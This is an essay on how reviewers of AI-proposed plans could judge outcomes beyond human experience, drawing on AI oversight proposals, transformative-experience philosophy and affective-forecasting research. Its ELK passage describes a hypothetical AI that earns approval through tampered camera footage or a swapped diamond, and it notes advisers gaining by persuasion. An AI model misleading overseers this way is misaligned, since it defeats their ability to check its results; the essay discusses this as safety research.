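# Judging whether the outcomes of superhuman plans are desirable when they lie beyond human experience

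## What are reviewers asked to judge?

Human approval of AI plans is an arrangement, so far mostly a proposal, in which an AI system drafts a plan and predicts its consequences, and a person or committee accepts or rejects the plan before anyone acts on it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm, like the idea partly because the people in charge do not need to be cleverer than the machine. A minister who could never design a power station can still choose between two designs if someone explains what each would cost and what it would do.

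The minister has lived with electric light, paid the bills and perhaps grown up downwind of a chimney, so when an engineer describes the result to her, she knows roughly what it would be like to live with. A system that plans much better than people may propose a future that nobody has comparable experience of. Even if its consequences were perfectly predictable, the people who must approve it might not know whether they want them.

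In what follows, the planner is the AI system that proposes plans and predicts their consequences. The reviewer is the person or group that must approve or reject a plan before anyone carries it out. The outcome is the state of the world, over time, that the plan would bring about.

### The open agency model

The most explicit version of this arrangement is in *The Open Agency Model* by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler contrasts it with an older picture in which one powerful system has its own goals, plans internally (perhaps in ways nobody can read) and then acts. People may get only one chance to set such a system's goals correctly. An open agency divides the work among separate roles, much as any large organisation does.

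Drexler names drug development as one task that suits Drexler's model. Suppose a health ministry wants a treatment for a resistant infection. It prompts several generative models with that goal, and they return a variety of plans. Other models, built to find fault, compare the plans and point out that one is slow and another is likely to damage the liver. The ministry picks a plan and discards the rest. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while monitoring systems report on progress so that the ministry can revise the plan. A plan has to exist outside the system that produced it, in a form that others can read, and Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. The process doesn't require weak components, and one very capable system could in principle fill several of the roles.

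Readers of Drexler's post were unsure how much of the choosing people would do themselves. One had assumed that real people would answer at every decision, and another replied that an AI model could check the plans against human preferences, since no person could read through terabytes of machine instructions. Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* is clearer. It assigns proposing, executing and overseeing to AI systems, with the overseers reporting to people, while humans choose among plans with advice from competing AI systems. Automating the check would still leave the question of which outcomes people would want, because the model needs human preferences to check the plans against.

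In the earlier *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gives the reason for leaving the choice with people, which is that human preferences may not reduce to a utility function, a single numerical scale that ranks every outcome. He therefore wants advisers to offer a set of options screened by the Pareto criterion, which discards an option only when another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose three plans are scored for health and privacy: the first gets 8 and 3, the second 5 and 6, and the third 4 and 5. The third is discarded because the second beats it on both counts, but the criterion doesn't rank the first against the second. However good the advisers are, the reviewer is therefore left with the decisions that require giving up some of one valuable thing for another.

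Drexler does not find this alarming. He argues that strategic decisions are rarely urgent, and that a decision maker who is short of time could look over a menu of presumably excellent options and go with a gut feeling. That is reasonable advice for choosing between two vaccines, but much less reassuring when the options lie outside the experience that formed the gut feeling. Drexler warns that systems that supply what people think they want can still turn out badly, but his examples are viral news and foods that stimulate appetite regardless of health, where people already have some idea of what a bad outcome looks like. He also expects people to keep revising long-term strategies, and in a later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, feedback revises the ends as well as the means. Such revision helps when reviewers can tell partway through that things are going badly.

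Reviewers would have far less to judge under another design with a similar name. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by the researcher who writes as davidad, sketches a scheme that he has since largely replaced with a programme called Safeguarded AI. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, explains that people would mostly write down minimal constraints that rule out catastrophe, and an AI system would have to prove that its strategy respects them. In their example, you don't need to understand music to know that your ears are safe below 80 decibels. People would not have to judge whole futures, but davidad hopes only to find constraints that ensure safety for a few weeks, until something better turns up. Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky. The scheme also settles conflicts between stakeholders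 by calculating how much each of them would gain from each policy, so somebody would still have to know what the stakeholders want.

### Prediction, understanding and value

A reviewer may hesitate over a plan for any of three reasons. She may not know what will happen. She may have an accurate prediction but lack the concepts to understand it. Or she may understand the prediction but have no view on whether the outcome is good.

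Most technical work on human oversight concerns the missing prediction. An influential example is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which sets out the approach of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, to the problem. It describes a hypothetical AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. The system searches through sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow, predicts what the security camera will show after each, and picks a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to human judges. Some sequences produce good footage because a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. The prediction model must in some sense contain that fact, since it predicted the footage correctly, and the problem is how to train a model to report such facts truthfully. This is hard because people can label only the cases they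 understand, and on those cases a model that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that reports what a human would believe.

The questions about the vault are at least easy to understand, since everyone knows what it means for a diamond to be gone. Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to narrow elicitation, their term for getting answers to questions that the asker already understands and that anyone who understood the situation would answer the same way. They don't try to explain new concepts or settle how words should apply in borderline cases.

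One of their examples shows how much this leaves out. Suppose overseers believe that bad air, or miasma, causes influenza, while an AI system's model of the world contains viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether miasma was present. If a virus was responsible, the system should preferably answer yes, because the pattern that the overseers call miasma has a real cause. If the guests were poisoned, it should answer no. Christiano and colleagues concede that the boundaries here are fuzzy. The overseers could get an answer that is correct in their own terms and still have no idea what a virus is. Nobody would have deceived them, but they would be poorly placed to judge, for example, a plan to vaccinate the city.

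Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser, people can postpone the hard questions about what they want. On this view, nobody should have to judge borderline cases while things are going well, and if it becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. But to evaluate very long-term futures, they write, people would need unfamiliar ideas and facts that narrow elicitation cannot convey. Deciding whether an alien form of life is morally valuable, for example, might require concepts that humans do not yet have. They suggest passing such judgments down a line of future people, each chosen by the one before.

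The alien case combines the difficulty of understanding an outcome with the difficulty of judging its value. A biologist might teach the reviewer enough about the creature for her to follow everything it does, and she could still not know whether its death would be a bad thing. The two difficulties probably can't be separated completely, since a person who learns what "exploitation" means also learns something about what to disapprove of. But a question of value can stay open after understanding is complete, as Robert Nozick's experience machine illustrates. This imaginary device would give its user any experiences she liked, all seeming entirely real from the inside. The thought experiment stipulates the facts and is easy to grasp. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, surveyed 1785 English-speaking philosophers, and according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 76.86% of the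 1642 who answered this question leaned towards staying out of the machine or firmly refused it, while 13.34% would enter or leaned that way. Most of them have a view, so the figures don't show anyone at a loss, but they do show that people can agree on every fact about a life and disagree about whether to live it.

From here on, this report assumes that the planner's forecast is honest and accurate. This is generous, since the problem in the ELK report remains real, but Drexler gives one reason to think the assumption is not absurd. Let *p* be the chance that a client accepts some advice, *V* the expected value of the result if she does, and *V₀* the value if she does not. If developers train an adviser to produce good results, it will maximise *pV* + (1 − *p*)*V₀*, so whenever *V* is larger than *V₀* it gains by persuading her, which raises *p*. If they train it to maximise *V* alone, it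 gains nothing by persuading her. Drexler admits that competition for customers may still favour appealing advice over sound advice. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the general point that being ready for advanced AI takes more than aligning it, that is, making its behaviour match what people intend. Even if developers solve all these problems and build an honest planner, people will still have to understand the outcome and decide whether they want it.

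### The example plan

As a running example, suppose a government asks a planner how to improve human life over the next generation, and one of the plans that survive the critics runs for thirty years. The plan ends aging, though people can still die in accidents. It moves most of waking life into shared simulated environments. It also has AI systems allocate goods, including houses, without prices or elections.

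The planner attaches a forecast as detailed as the reviewers care to request.

| Part of the plan | What the forecast settles | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| The end of aging | How many people die each year and from what; how many children people have | Whether a life with no expected end is better than one of ninety years; how much it matters if children become rare |
| Simulated environments | How long people spend there and with whom; rates of loneliness and depression | Whether work and friendship there are worth as much as they are outside |
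| Allocation by AI systems | Who receives what, how long they wait, what happens when they complain | Whether people who lack nothing, and decide nothing together, are well governed |
| The whole | What the inhabitants say about their lives in year thirty | How much their verdict should count for reviewers today |

Some of the undecided entries are hard to judge because familiar concepts don't clearly apply to them. A person who receives a house from the planner's allocation systems is a little like a customer, a voter, and a child living on its parents' money, and the comparison a reviewer chooses will probably determine much of how she feels about the arrangement. Concepts of age raise the same problem. "Middle-aged" and "retired" get their meaning from a life of a certain length, so a reviewer who reads a forecast of how a healthy woman of 140 spends her week can't tell from it what stage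 of life the woman has reached, or whether she is in a stage at all.

In other cases the concepts are good enough, but people disagree. Before the PhilPapers results came out, Tamay (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to guess what share of philosophers would choose immortality. The actual share was 44.92%. Neither this question nor Nozick's matches the example plan exactly. Ending aging does not make anyone immortal, and the plan's simulated environments contain other people, whose absence is one reason many readers reject the experience machine. Someone could therefore refuse the machine and consistently accept the plan. Still, if professional philosophers are this divided over simple versions of such questions, a better forecast is unlikely to bring a committee to agreement on the complicated one.

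Narrow elicitation would still be useful here. Reviewers could ask whether anyone goes hungry, whether anyone entered the simulated environments under threat, and whether the contented people in the forecast are real people or convincing imitations. Those questions have answers, and a bad answer would be reason enough to reject the plan. Asking whether the inhabitants still have careers is more like asking whether a strawberry that an AI system assembled from scratch is really a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues raise that question but do not expect the system to answer it, because our use of the word does not settle it.

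One could treat Christiano and colleagues' remark about ambiguity as a rule and reject any plan that raises questions of this sort. The rule would be a good guard against disguised catastrophe, but it would also exclude every sufficiently novel improvement if it were applied forever. They do not intend that, since they want people to settle the hard questions eventually.

If reviewers wrongly approve the example plan, they commit everyone to a way of life that people would have refused had they understood it, and the institutions that could reverse the decision may no longer exist. If they wrongly reject the plan only because its outcome is unfamiliar, people will continue to age and die when they would have welcomed the alternative.

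## Can anyone value a life they have never lived?

People deciding whether to emigrate or have a child usually try to imagine the life that would follow and ask themselves whether they would like it. A reviewer reading the forecast for the example plan would probably do the same. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) that for some decisions this method fails however hard the person tries, because her past experience gives her no basis for imagining that life.

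### Paul's argument

Paul starts from the standard theory of rational choice. To calculate the expected value of an option, you list its possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results:

expected value = *p₁v₁* + *p₂v₂* + … + *pₙvₙ*

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a $100 bet on a football team with an even chance of winning. A win earns $105 and a loss costs $100, so the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50.

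The bookmaker states those values in advance. Paul says that in a personal decision, much of an outcome's value is subjective value, meaning the value to a person of what it is like to live through it, and that people normally estimate this by imagining themselves there. This works well for choosing between chocolate and strawberry ice cream when someone has eaten both, because they can recall each one and pick.

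The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every scientific fact about colour, but when she finally sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson was arguing about whether the physical facts are all the facts there are. L. A. Paul makes a smaller point, that an ordinary person in Mary's position could not know beforehand whether seeing red would delight or terrify her, or how strongly.

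Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be her, for instance by replacing her core preferences. A transformative experience is both. Tasting Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, is usually only epistemically transformative. Becoming a vampire, the example that opens Paul's 2014 book on the subject, would be both, because no human knows what it is like to live forever on blood, and anyone who became a vampire would then have a vampire's preferences.

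Paul's main case is having a first child. She thinks looking after other people's children is not similar enough. A woman who has never had a child doesn't know whether she will feel joy or despair when it arrives, or whether she will still care as much about her career or her cat, so one of the *v*s in the sum is missing. Paul denies that the special rules for deciding under ignorance can help. The maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, doesn't require probabilities but still requires values. The woman also can't ignore the missing value, because it might be large enough to outweigh everything else on her list.

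Paul thinks nobody can rationally decide whether to have children based on what they expect parenthood to be like, though a guess may turn out right by luck. She doesn't think either choice is wrong. Her argument also implies that a reviewer who rejects the example plan because she can just tell that she would hate it has no better grounds than one who approves it because it sounds delightful.

How much of the plan is transformative in this sense depends on what the reader has already experienced. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has suggested that someone who raised a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that such a person may already have been through the transformation. A reviewer who has spent years in online games likewise knows more than her colleagues about living in simulated environments,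 though none of them knows from experience what it is like to be a healthy woman of 140.

In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) identifies three assumptions behind the argument: that people deliberate by consulting real values in their heads, that subjective value matters in these decisions, and that imagination is the proper way to find it. Many economists reject the first. They define a preference as whatever a person's choices reveal, and they consider a parent rational as long as those choices are consistent. This removes the puzzle, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has yet to make a choice. Challenging the other two assumptions is more promising.

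### Deciding without the missing value

Not knowing what a life would feel like may matter less than Paul thinks. Kauppinen, in *What's So Great About Experience?*, argues that the most important goods in a life, such as achievement and friendship, are good for people whether or not they feel good. His example is the painter Gauguin, who left his family and moved to Tahiti. Gauguin could know that becoming a great artist was better than remaining a mediocre one, and perhaps judge where that was more likely to happen, without knowing what life in Tahiti would be like or whether he would succeed. Kauppinen recommends what he calls story-regarding choices, in which a person asks whether an option continues something worthwhile she has already begun and fits her commitments. He adds that people tend to overestimate how much major events will change their happiness, so how the outcome will feel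 is less of a worry than it seems.

This would help the reviewers somewhat. If the forecast showed that nobody ever finished anything, they could reject the plan without knowing what life under it felt like. But the forecast doesn't settle whether work and friendship are worth as much in the simulated environments as outside them, so Kauppinen's goods are hard to count in the strangest parts of the plan. Paul also doubts that anyone can separate these goods from the experience of them. In a reply to Kauppinen quoted in Pereira's *Transformative Experiences*, she writes that valuing love or friendship without the lived experience leads to "a weird sort of zombification of what we are supposed to value". Kauppinen concedes that Paul's sceptical argument stands in rare cases, where a choice has dramatic, lasting and unpredictable effects on experience. The example plan looks like one of these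 cases for anyone relying on their own imagination.

Paul proposes that you can rationally choose a new life based on whether you want to find out what it is like, even though you can't know this in advance. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, thinks this is right for durian, a strong-tasting fruit that a curious person can try safely. It is much less convincing for going to war. The war may be unjust, and most people would find a recruit frivolous if he said he had joined to see what fighting felt like.

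Kauppinen illustrates the same objection with invented numbers. Suppose discovering what parenthood is like is worth 10 points, and never discovering what lasting childlessness is like is worth −5. Having a child then scores 5 for discovery, and not having one scores −5 by the same reckoning, a difference of 10 points. But being a parent might itself be worth anything from −100 to 100, while the childless life is worth between 20 and 60. Parenthood could therefore be worse by as much as 160 points or better by as much as 80, so it would be odd to choose based on a 10-point difference in discovery. It would be even odder for a reviewer to approve the example plan for a whole country because she was curious to see how it turned out.

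### Estimating the missing value

Most people facing a choice of this sort ask someone who has already made it. Paul answers that no description will tell you what Vegemite tastes like. That seems right, but you may not need to know the taste to make the choice. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. Looking is surely rational. How much a person will value an experience is separate from what it is like, and calculating the expected value of a choice requires only the first.

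Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, turns this into a general method. (The problem is a personal one for him: he had spent more than ten years trying to decide whether to adopt a child.) Instead of a single outcome, "I become a parent", whose value is unknown, he lists several, each of which includes a rating. In his simplified example, 10% of parents rate parenthood at 10, 60% rate it at 3 and 30% rate it at −12. The value of "I become a parent and rate it at 3" is simply 3, so the only thing left to estimate is how probable each rating is, and ordinary decision theory can cope with that. If a prospective parent takes the percentages as her own probabilities, the sum is

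0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

If she rates staying childless at 0, she should narrowly decide against having a child, even though seven in ten parents are glad they had one. A survey that only counted how many parents were glad would have led her to have one.

Paul objects that such a choice would be inauthentic. She imagines Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy, deciding against having one because of a calculation about other people. Pettigrew replies that Sally would be using other people's reports as evidence about her own values, not adopting theirs. This seems a good answer, and Paul allows something close to it in extreme cases. According to Villiger, she accepts that a person can authentically refuse heroin without trying it, because science predicts the outcome so reliably.

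A more serious difficulty comes from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose you know that 0.7% of living people will die within the year, and you conclude that Pettigrew has a 0.7% chance of dying. But he is also 35 and male, and you haven't ruled out that the rates for those groups are quite different. On Moss's view, you therefore don't know his chances. Similarly, a woman who knows what share of parents are happy may not know whether she resembles them.

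An honest and accurate planner would largely remove this difficulty, since it could forecast each person's rating separately. Paul grants that if a perfect duplicate of you had a child and then told you what values to assign, you could complete the calculation. She dismisses the idea as science fiction, which is fair for someone choosing parenthood today, but an accurate forecast of how you would rate the new life would give you much the same information. With such a planner, reviewers could assign a rating to an outcome they could not imagine. They would still have to decide how to use that rating, because it would come from someone whose values the plan had changed.

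### Weighing present values against later ones

Even a person with a perfect forecast of her future ratings may not know which of her ratings to act on. As Pettigrew observed in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), it seems right in some cases to go by present values, in others by later ones, and in others by both. In one example from his book, Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love it now but probably won't then, and his present enthusiasm seems a poor reason to pay for it. In another, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that would make a child conceived now very likely to develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and would not swap it for any other, but her later gladness seems a poor reason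 not to wait.

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person, as he puts it in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, as a kind of corporate body made up of selves with different values. Each self has a weight, and the person chooses by the weighted average. Suppose a citizen considers the example plan. Her present self rates the change at −2 and the status quo at 0. Her later self has a 0.7 chance of rating the change at 10 and a 0.3 chance of rating it at −5, which averages 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. If *w* is the weight of the present self and 1 − *w* that of the later one, the change is worth

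−2*w* + 5.5(1 − *w*) = 5.5 − 7.5*w*.

This is above 0, the value of the status quo, only if *w* is below 5.5 ÷ 7.5, or about 0.73. With equal weights, the change is better by 1.75. The status quo is better only if the present self gets almost three times the weight of the later one.

The threshold moves a good deal if the inputs do:

| Assumption | Later self's average | Change wins if *w* is below |
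|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.5 | 0.73 |
| Present self rates the change at −20 instead of −2 | 5.5 | 0.22 |
| Later self is as likely to rate it at −5 as at 10 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| Later self's ratings count double | 11 | 0.85 |
| Later self's ratings count half | 2.75 | 0.58 |

The last two rows may reflect only a different conversion between the two selves' scales, as if one reported temperatures in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit, rather than any difference in how people feel. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to ways of matching the scales. Paul, in a 2022 response that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, objects that he assumes meaningful comparisons are possible, and research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult.

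Even if the scales can be matched, *w* still has to be set. Standard decision theory uses only the preferences a person has when she chooses, so *w* is 1 and the plan fails at −2. But that rule doesn't explain why Erik pays for the theme park. Another option is to give every year the same weight. If the citizen spends one year deciding and thirty living under the plan, *w* is 1/31, or about 0.03, and the plan passes easily. But so would almost any plan that lasted long enough and left people pleased with it, no matter how it had changed their minds, and Deborah would have no reason to wait.

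One could also weight later selves by how closely they resemble the present one. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argued that personal identity consists in continuities that come in degrees, and that a past commitment binds a person less as their psychological connections to their earlier self weaken. He later described a young Russian socialist, due to inherit a fortune, who asks his wife to regard him as dead if he ever loses his ideals. If weights reflected this idea, a plan that leaves people much as they are might get a *w* of 0.6 and score +1, while one that changes them so much that *w* rises to 0.8 would score −0.5, even if the people living under it would be just as pleased. This captures some of what people fear about being changed, but it also counts against changes for the better, such as growing out of a prejudice.

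Giving more weight to whichever self has the better values, as most of us are probably doing in Deborah's case, requires knowing which values are better, and a reviewer who already knew that would hardly need the calculation. No rule for setting *w* seems to give acceptable answers in every case, and choosing the weight is itself a value judgment. But reviewers may not always need a precise weight. If they agree that *w* is between 0.3 and 0.6 and the threshold is 0.73, every weight in their range gives the same verdict. They need to argue further only when the threshold falls inside that range.

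Paul also objects that the method makes a person treat her own future self as if it were somebody else. This objection is weaker for a reviewer, since she is deciding mostly for other people.

### From one person to a society

Philosophers have developed these ideas mainly for individuals, but applying them to a whole society is easier in one respect. Paul restricts her argument to personal decisions and sets aside their effects on other people. Nobody thinks a health minister is inauthentic for choosing a vaccine based on trial results without imagining herself as each patient. If Sally's reliance on statistics seems strange, that is because she is deciding about her own life.

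In other respects, judging the example plan is harder than deciding whether to become a parent. A prospective parent can talk to people who have children, including some she knew before they became parents. If a friend says that parenthood is exhausting but wonderful, she can ask him what he means by wonderful. No one has lived under the example plan, so the reviewers have only the planner's predictions of what people would say. If the people in the forecast describe their lives in terms that have no meaning yet, the reviewers can't ask them to explain.

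Parents also live among people who have no children. Paul defines "Lucky Parents" as those whose lives are better for having a child, and the evidence about how many there are comes largely from comparing parents with the childless. She cites studies in which childless people report much the same life satisfaction as parents whose children have left home. If the whole society adopts the example plan, no untransformed group remains for comparison. The planner could forecast the society that would have existed otherwise, but nobody in year thirty could observe that society to check the forecast. Even a citizen who refused to take part would lose the status quo that she rated at 0. If her neighbours spend most of their waking hours in simulated environments, for example, the streets around her will be quiet.

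Many of those affected would not have chosen the change. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd, two philosophers of illness whose work Villiger describes, distinguish transformations that people choose from those that simply happen to them, such as the onset of a genetic disease. A reviewer who approves the example plan chooses the transformation, but for a citizen who opposed it, the change is closer to the disease. A person who accepts the earlier 0.3 chance of rating her new life at −5 takes that risk on her own behalf. If the same figures describe shares of a population of ten million, three million people will certainly end up at −5, some of them after voting against the plan. The average is still 5.5, but whether the gains of the other seven million make up for this is a question of fairness between people, which can't be settled with Pettigrew's weights for one person's earlier and later selves.

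Parents already make choices of this kind for their children. If a child is deaf, they must decide, usually before the child is three, whether to choose a cochlear implant, a device that gives a form of hearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who grows up in a deaf community cannot assess the hearing life she might have had, and vice versa. The parents can at least talk to adults from both communities. A government considering the example plan would be deciding for everyone at once. One of the two communities would not yet exist, and the other would disappear if the government approved the plan.

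People's later approval would not be reliable evidence either. In a paper on nudges, policies that steer people towards an option without forbidding the others, Pettigrew discusses cases in which people approve of having been steered only because the steering changed their values. Adults under the plan would at least have had other values first, and most of today's adults would still be alive in year thirty because the plan ends aging. But a child born in year ten would have no earlier self to include in the calculation, so if the reviewers gave weight to present values in her case, they would be counting the values of her parents' generation.

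## How far do people misjudge unfamiliar outcomes?

Pettigrew's method takes its ratings from a forecast, but reviewers will also have their own feelings about the example plan. Suppose the planner predicts that most people in year thirty will be cheerful, but a reviewer is sure that she would be miserable. If the forecast is accurate, her expectation is wrong for most people and quite possibly for herself. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting, and since the 1990s they have often compared such predictions with what people report after the event.

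People predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad, according to *Affective forecasting*, a review by the Happier Lives Institute, which studies wellbeing. They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

### Recovery and attention

American universities usually decide after some years whether to give a junior professor a permanent post, called tenure. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin to predict how happy they would be in general, on a scale from 1 to 7, in the years after getting tenure and after being refused it. They also asked 67 people who had already received their decision how happy they were.

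| | Granted tenure | Refused tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5, predicted | 5.90 | 3.42 |
| Years 1–5, reported | 5.24 | 4.71 |
| Years 6–10, predicted | 5.65 | 4.97 |
| Years 6–10, reported | 5.82 | 5.23 |

The professors expected refusal to leave them about two and a half points less happy than success for the first five years. Among those who had already been refused or succeeded, the gap was about half a point, which could be chance, since only seven people in the sample had been refused recently. The predictions for years six to ten were about right. The professors seem to have known that they would recover but underestimated how quickly.

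The professors who would have taken refusal hardest may also have worked hardest to avoid it, which would make the refused group unusually resilient. To avoid this problem, Gilbert and colleagues followed the same people before and after an event they could not control. They questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Ann Richards lost. Her supporters had predicted that their happiness would average 4.07 if she lost, but it averaged 5.33, slightly above the 5.00 they had reported on election day. Their opinion of the winner, George W. Bush, had also improved, though they hadn't expected it to and he had not yet taken office.

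Across these studies and a similar one on romantic breakups, people overestimated the effects of bad events much more than those of good ones. If reviewers do the same, they will tend to reject plans that mix losses with gains, even when they understand both.

Gilbert and colleagues attribute part of this asymmetry to what they call the psychological immune system, the excuses and changes of mind that make bad news bearable, mostly without people noticing. In one experiment, female students applied for a $25 job trying out products by answering questions into a microphone. Some believed a single business student would decide, using questions of doubtful relevance. Others believed three would decide and would turn an applicant down only if they all agreed. Every applicant was then rejected.

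The students had expected to be about two points less happy on a ten-point scale, both immediately and ten minutes later, whether a panel or a single judge rejected them. Ten minutes after the rejection, those rejected by the panel were 1.26 points less happy than at the start, while those rejected by the single judge had returned to their starting level. It is easier to dismiss the decision of one ill-informed judge than that of three careful ones, but the students did not anticipate this. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an overall test of the pattern was not significant and the result depends on narrower comparisons planned in advance.

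A reviewer who imagines losing her vote under the example plan may likewise picture the loss but not the reasons she would find within a few months for not minding it. She may also picture the wrong event. Gilbert and colleagues point out that "going blind" could mean losing one's sight slowly to a congenital condition or suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire, and that people tend to imagine one version and forget the others. "The end of aging" is at least as vague. The planner can help by describing the version that would happen.

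A detailed forecast can also mislead by directing attention to whatever is new. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in southern California. Some rated their own lives from −5 to 5, while others rated the life of a student with similar values and interests at one of the other universities. After adjusting for differences between the student populations, they found that overall satisfaction differed between the regions by only 0.01 points. But both groups expected the Californian student to be happier, Midwesterners by 0.57 points and Californians by 0.64.

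The students were right about the weather. Californians were about four points more satisfied with their winters, much as everyone had guessed, but this made no difference to how satisfied they were with life as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman call the mistake a focusing illusion: whatever a person attends to while making a judgment gets too much weight in it. Someone comparing Ohio with Los Angeles thinks about sunshine, whereas someone living in Los Angeles thinks about exams and friends. They had set out to learn whether people can predict how a changed climate would affect the wellbeing of future generations, and they suspected that people would exaggerate the effect. (The Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, supported the work.)

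The order of questions can produce the same illusion. Schkade and Kahneman describe an experiment in which students said how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the last month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question did. A committee that spends the morning discussing simulated environments before voting on the example plan is likely to base its vote mostly on them, even though people living under the plan would probably spend much of their day thinking about other things, such as family or meals.

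The studies so far rely on people's overall judgments of their own happiness, which they may get wrong or exaggerate to avoid seeming to complain. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) therefore measured mood as it happened. It compared 49 people with kidney failure with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. Most of the patients would have needed a machine to clean their blood three times a week, for about three hours each time. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times through the day, and they recorded how they had felt just before each beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

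The dialysis patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83. The difference was not significant, and the study was large enough that it would probably have detected a gap of 0.23. When the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they predicted an average of −0.38. They wrongly expected life on dialysis to be unpleasant on balance, even though people are usually good at predicting whether something will feel good or bad.

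Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, but Riis and colleagues also questioned many of those who declined, whose average mood was 0.74. It is harder to rule out that patients use the scale differently. Someone who has been ill for years might rate an hour as very pleasant when a healthy person would call it slightly pleasant. Riis and colleagues doubt this, because in related work the gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings persisted on scales with more clearly defined points.

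The patients also overestimated how good their lives would have been if their kidneys had never failed. They guessed that they would have averaged 1.16, well above what healthy people reported. They had adapted to their illness without realizing how much. People living under the example plan might make a similar mistake about life today, so a reviewer should not assume that they could compare the two fairly just because they had lived through the change.

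### A dispute about the questions

Some of the bias may come from how psychologists ask the questions. In the usual study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general", and later they rate their general happiness without anyone mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people take the first question to be about the event itself, in which case their predictions and later ratings measure different things.

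They tested this with 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Before the vote, the students predicted how happy they would be if Obama won, and the wording of the question made almost no difference to their answers. After he won, some rated how happy they were in general, and others rated how happy they were about his victory. On the general question, Obama's supporters had overestimated their happiness and McCain's supporters had greatly overestimated their unhappiness. On the question about his victory, McCain's supporters had predicted accurately, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted. Predictions correlated with later ratings at 0.89 for the specific question and only 0.30 for the general one.

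Levine and colleagues then asked another group of students what they thought the general question meant. Depending on how the choices were worded, 75% or 81% said it was about their feelings when thinking of the election. In another study, students predicted on a nine-point scale how happy they would be after an exam. Adding two questions that separated feelings about the grade from overall mood made the predictions less extreme. Predicted happiness rose from 4.33 to 5.14 for a disappointing grade and fell from 8.44 to 7.38 for a surprisingly good one.

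Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had both worked on the tenure study, replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They mainly criticized a meta-analysis, a pooling of earlier results, that Levine and colleagues had used to support their experiments. They said it left out many contrary studies, misclassified or miscoded others, and merged conditions designed to have opposite effects. Levine and colleagues answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern was the same after they made the exclusions and changes their critics wanted.

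The two sides still disagree about how well people predict their feelings about an event, but Levine and colleagues never claimed that the whole bias was an artefact. Their objection also applies less to the dialysis study, because Riis and colleagues asked healthy people what percentage of their time they would spend in each of five moods. People are unlikely to mistake that for a question about how they would feel when thinking about their kidneys.

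A reviewer may be quite good at predicting how citizens would feel when they remembered that there were no more elections, but she is probably much worse at predicting how often they would remember it. Separating the two questions lets her answer the first herself and ask the planner to answer the second.

### Reports from people who have been there

People can predict how much they will enjoy an experience more accurately by learning how much someone else enjoyed it than by imagining it themselves. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and a profile he had written, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's errors were about half as large, though most of the women believed the profile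 was the better guide.

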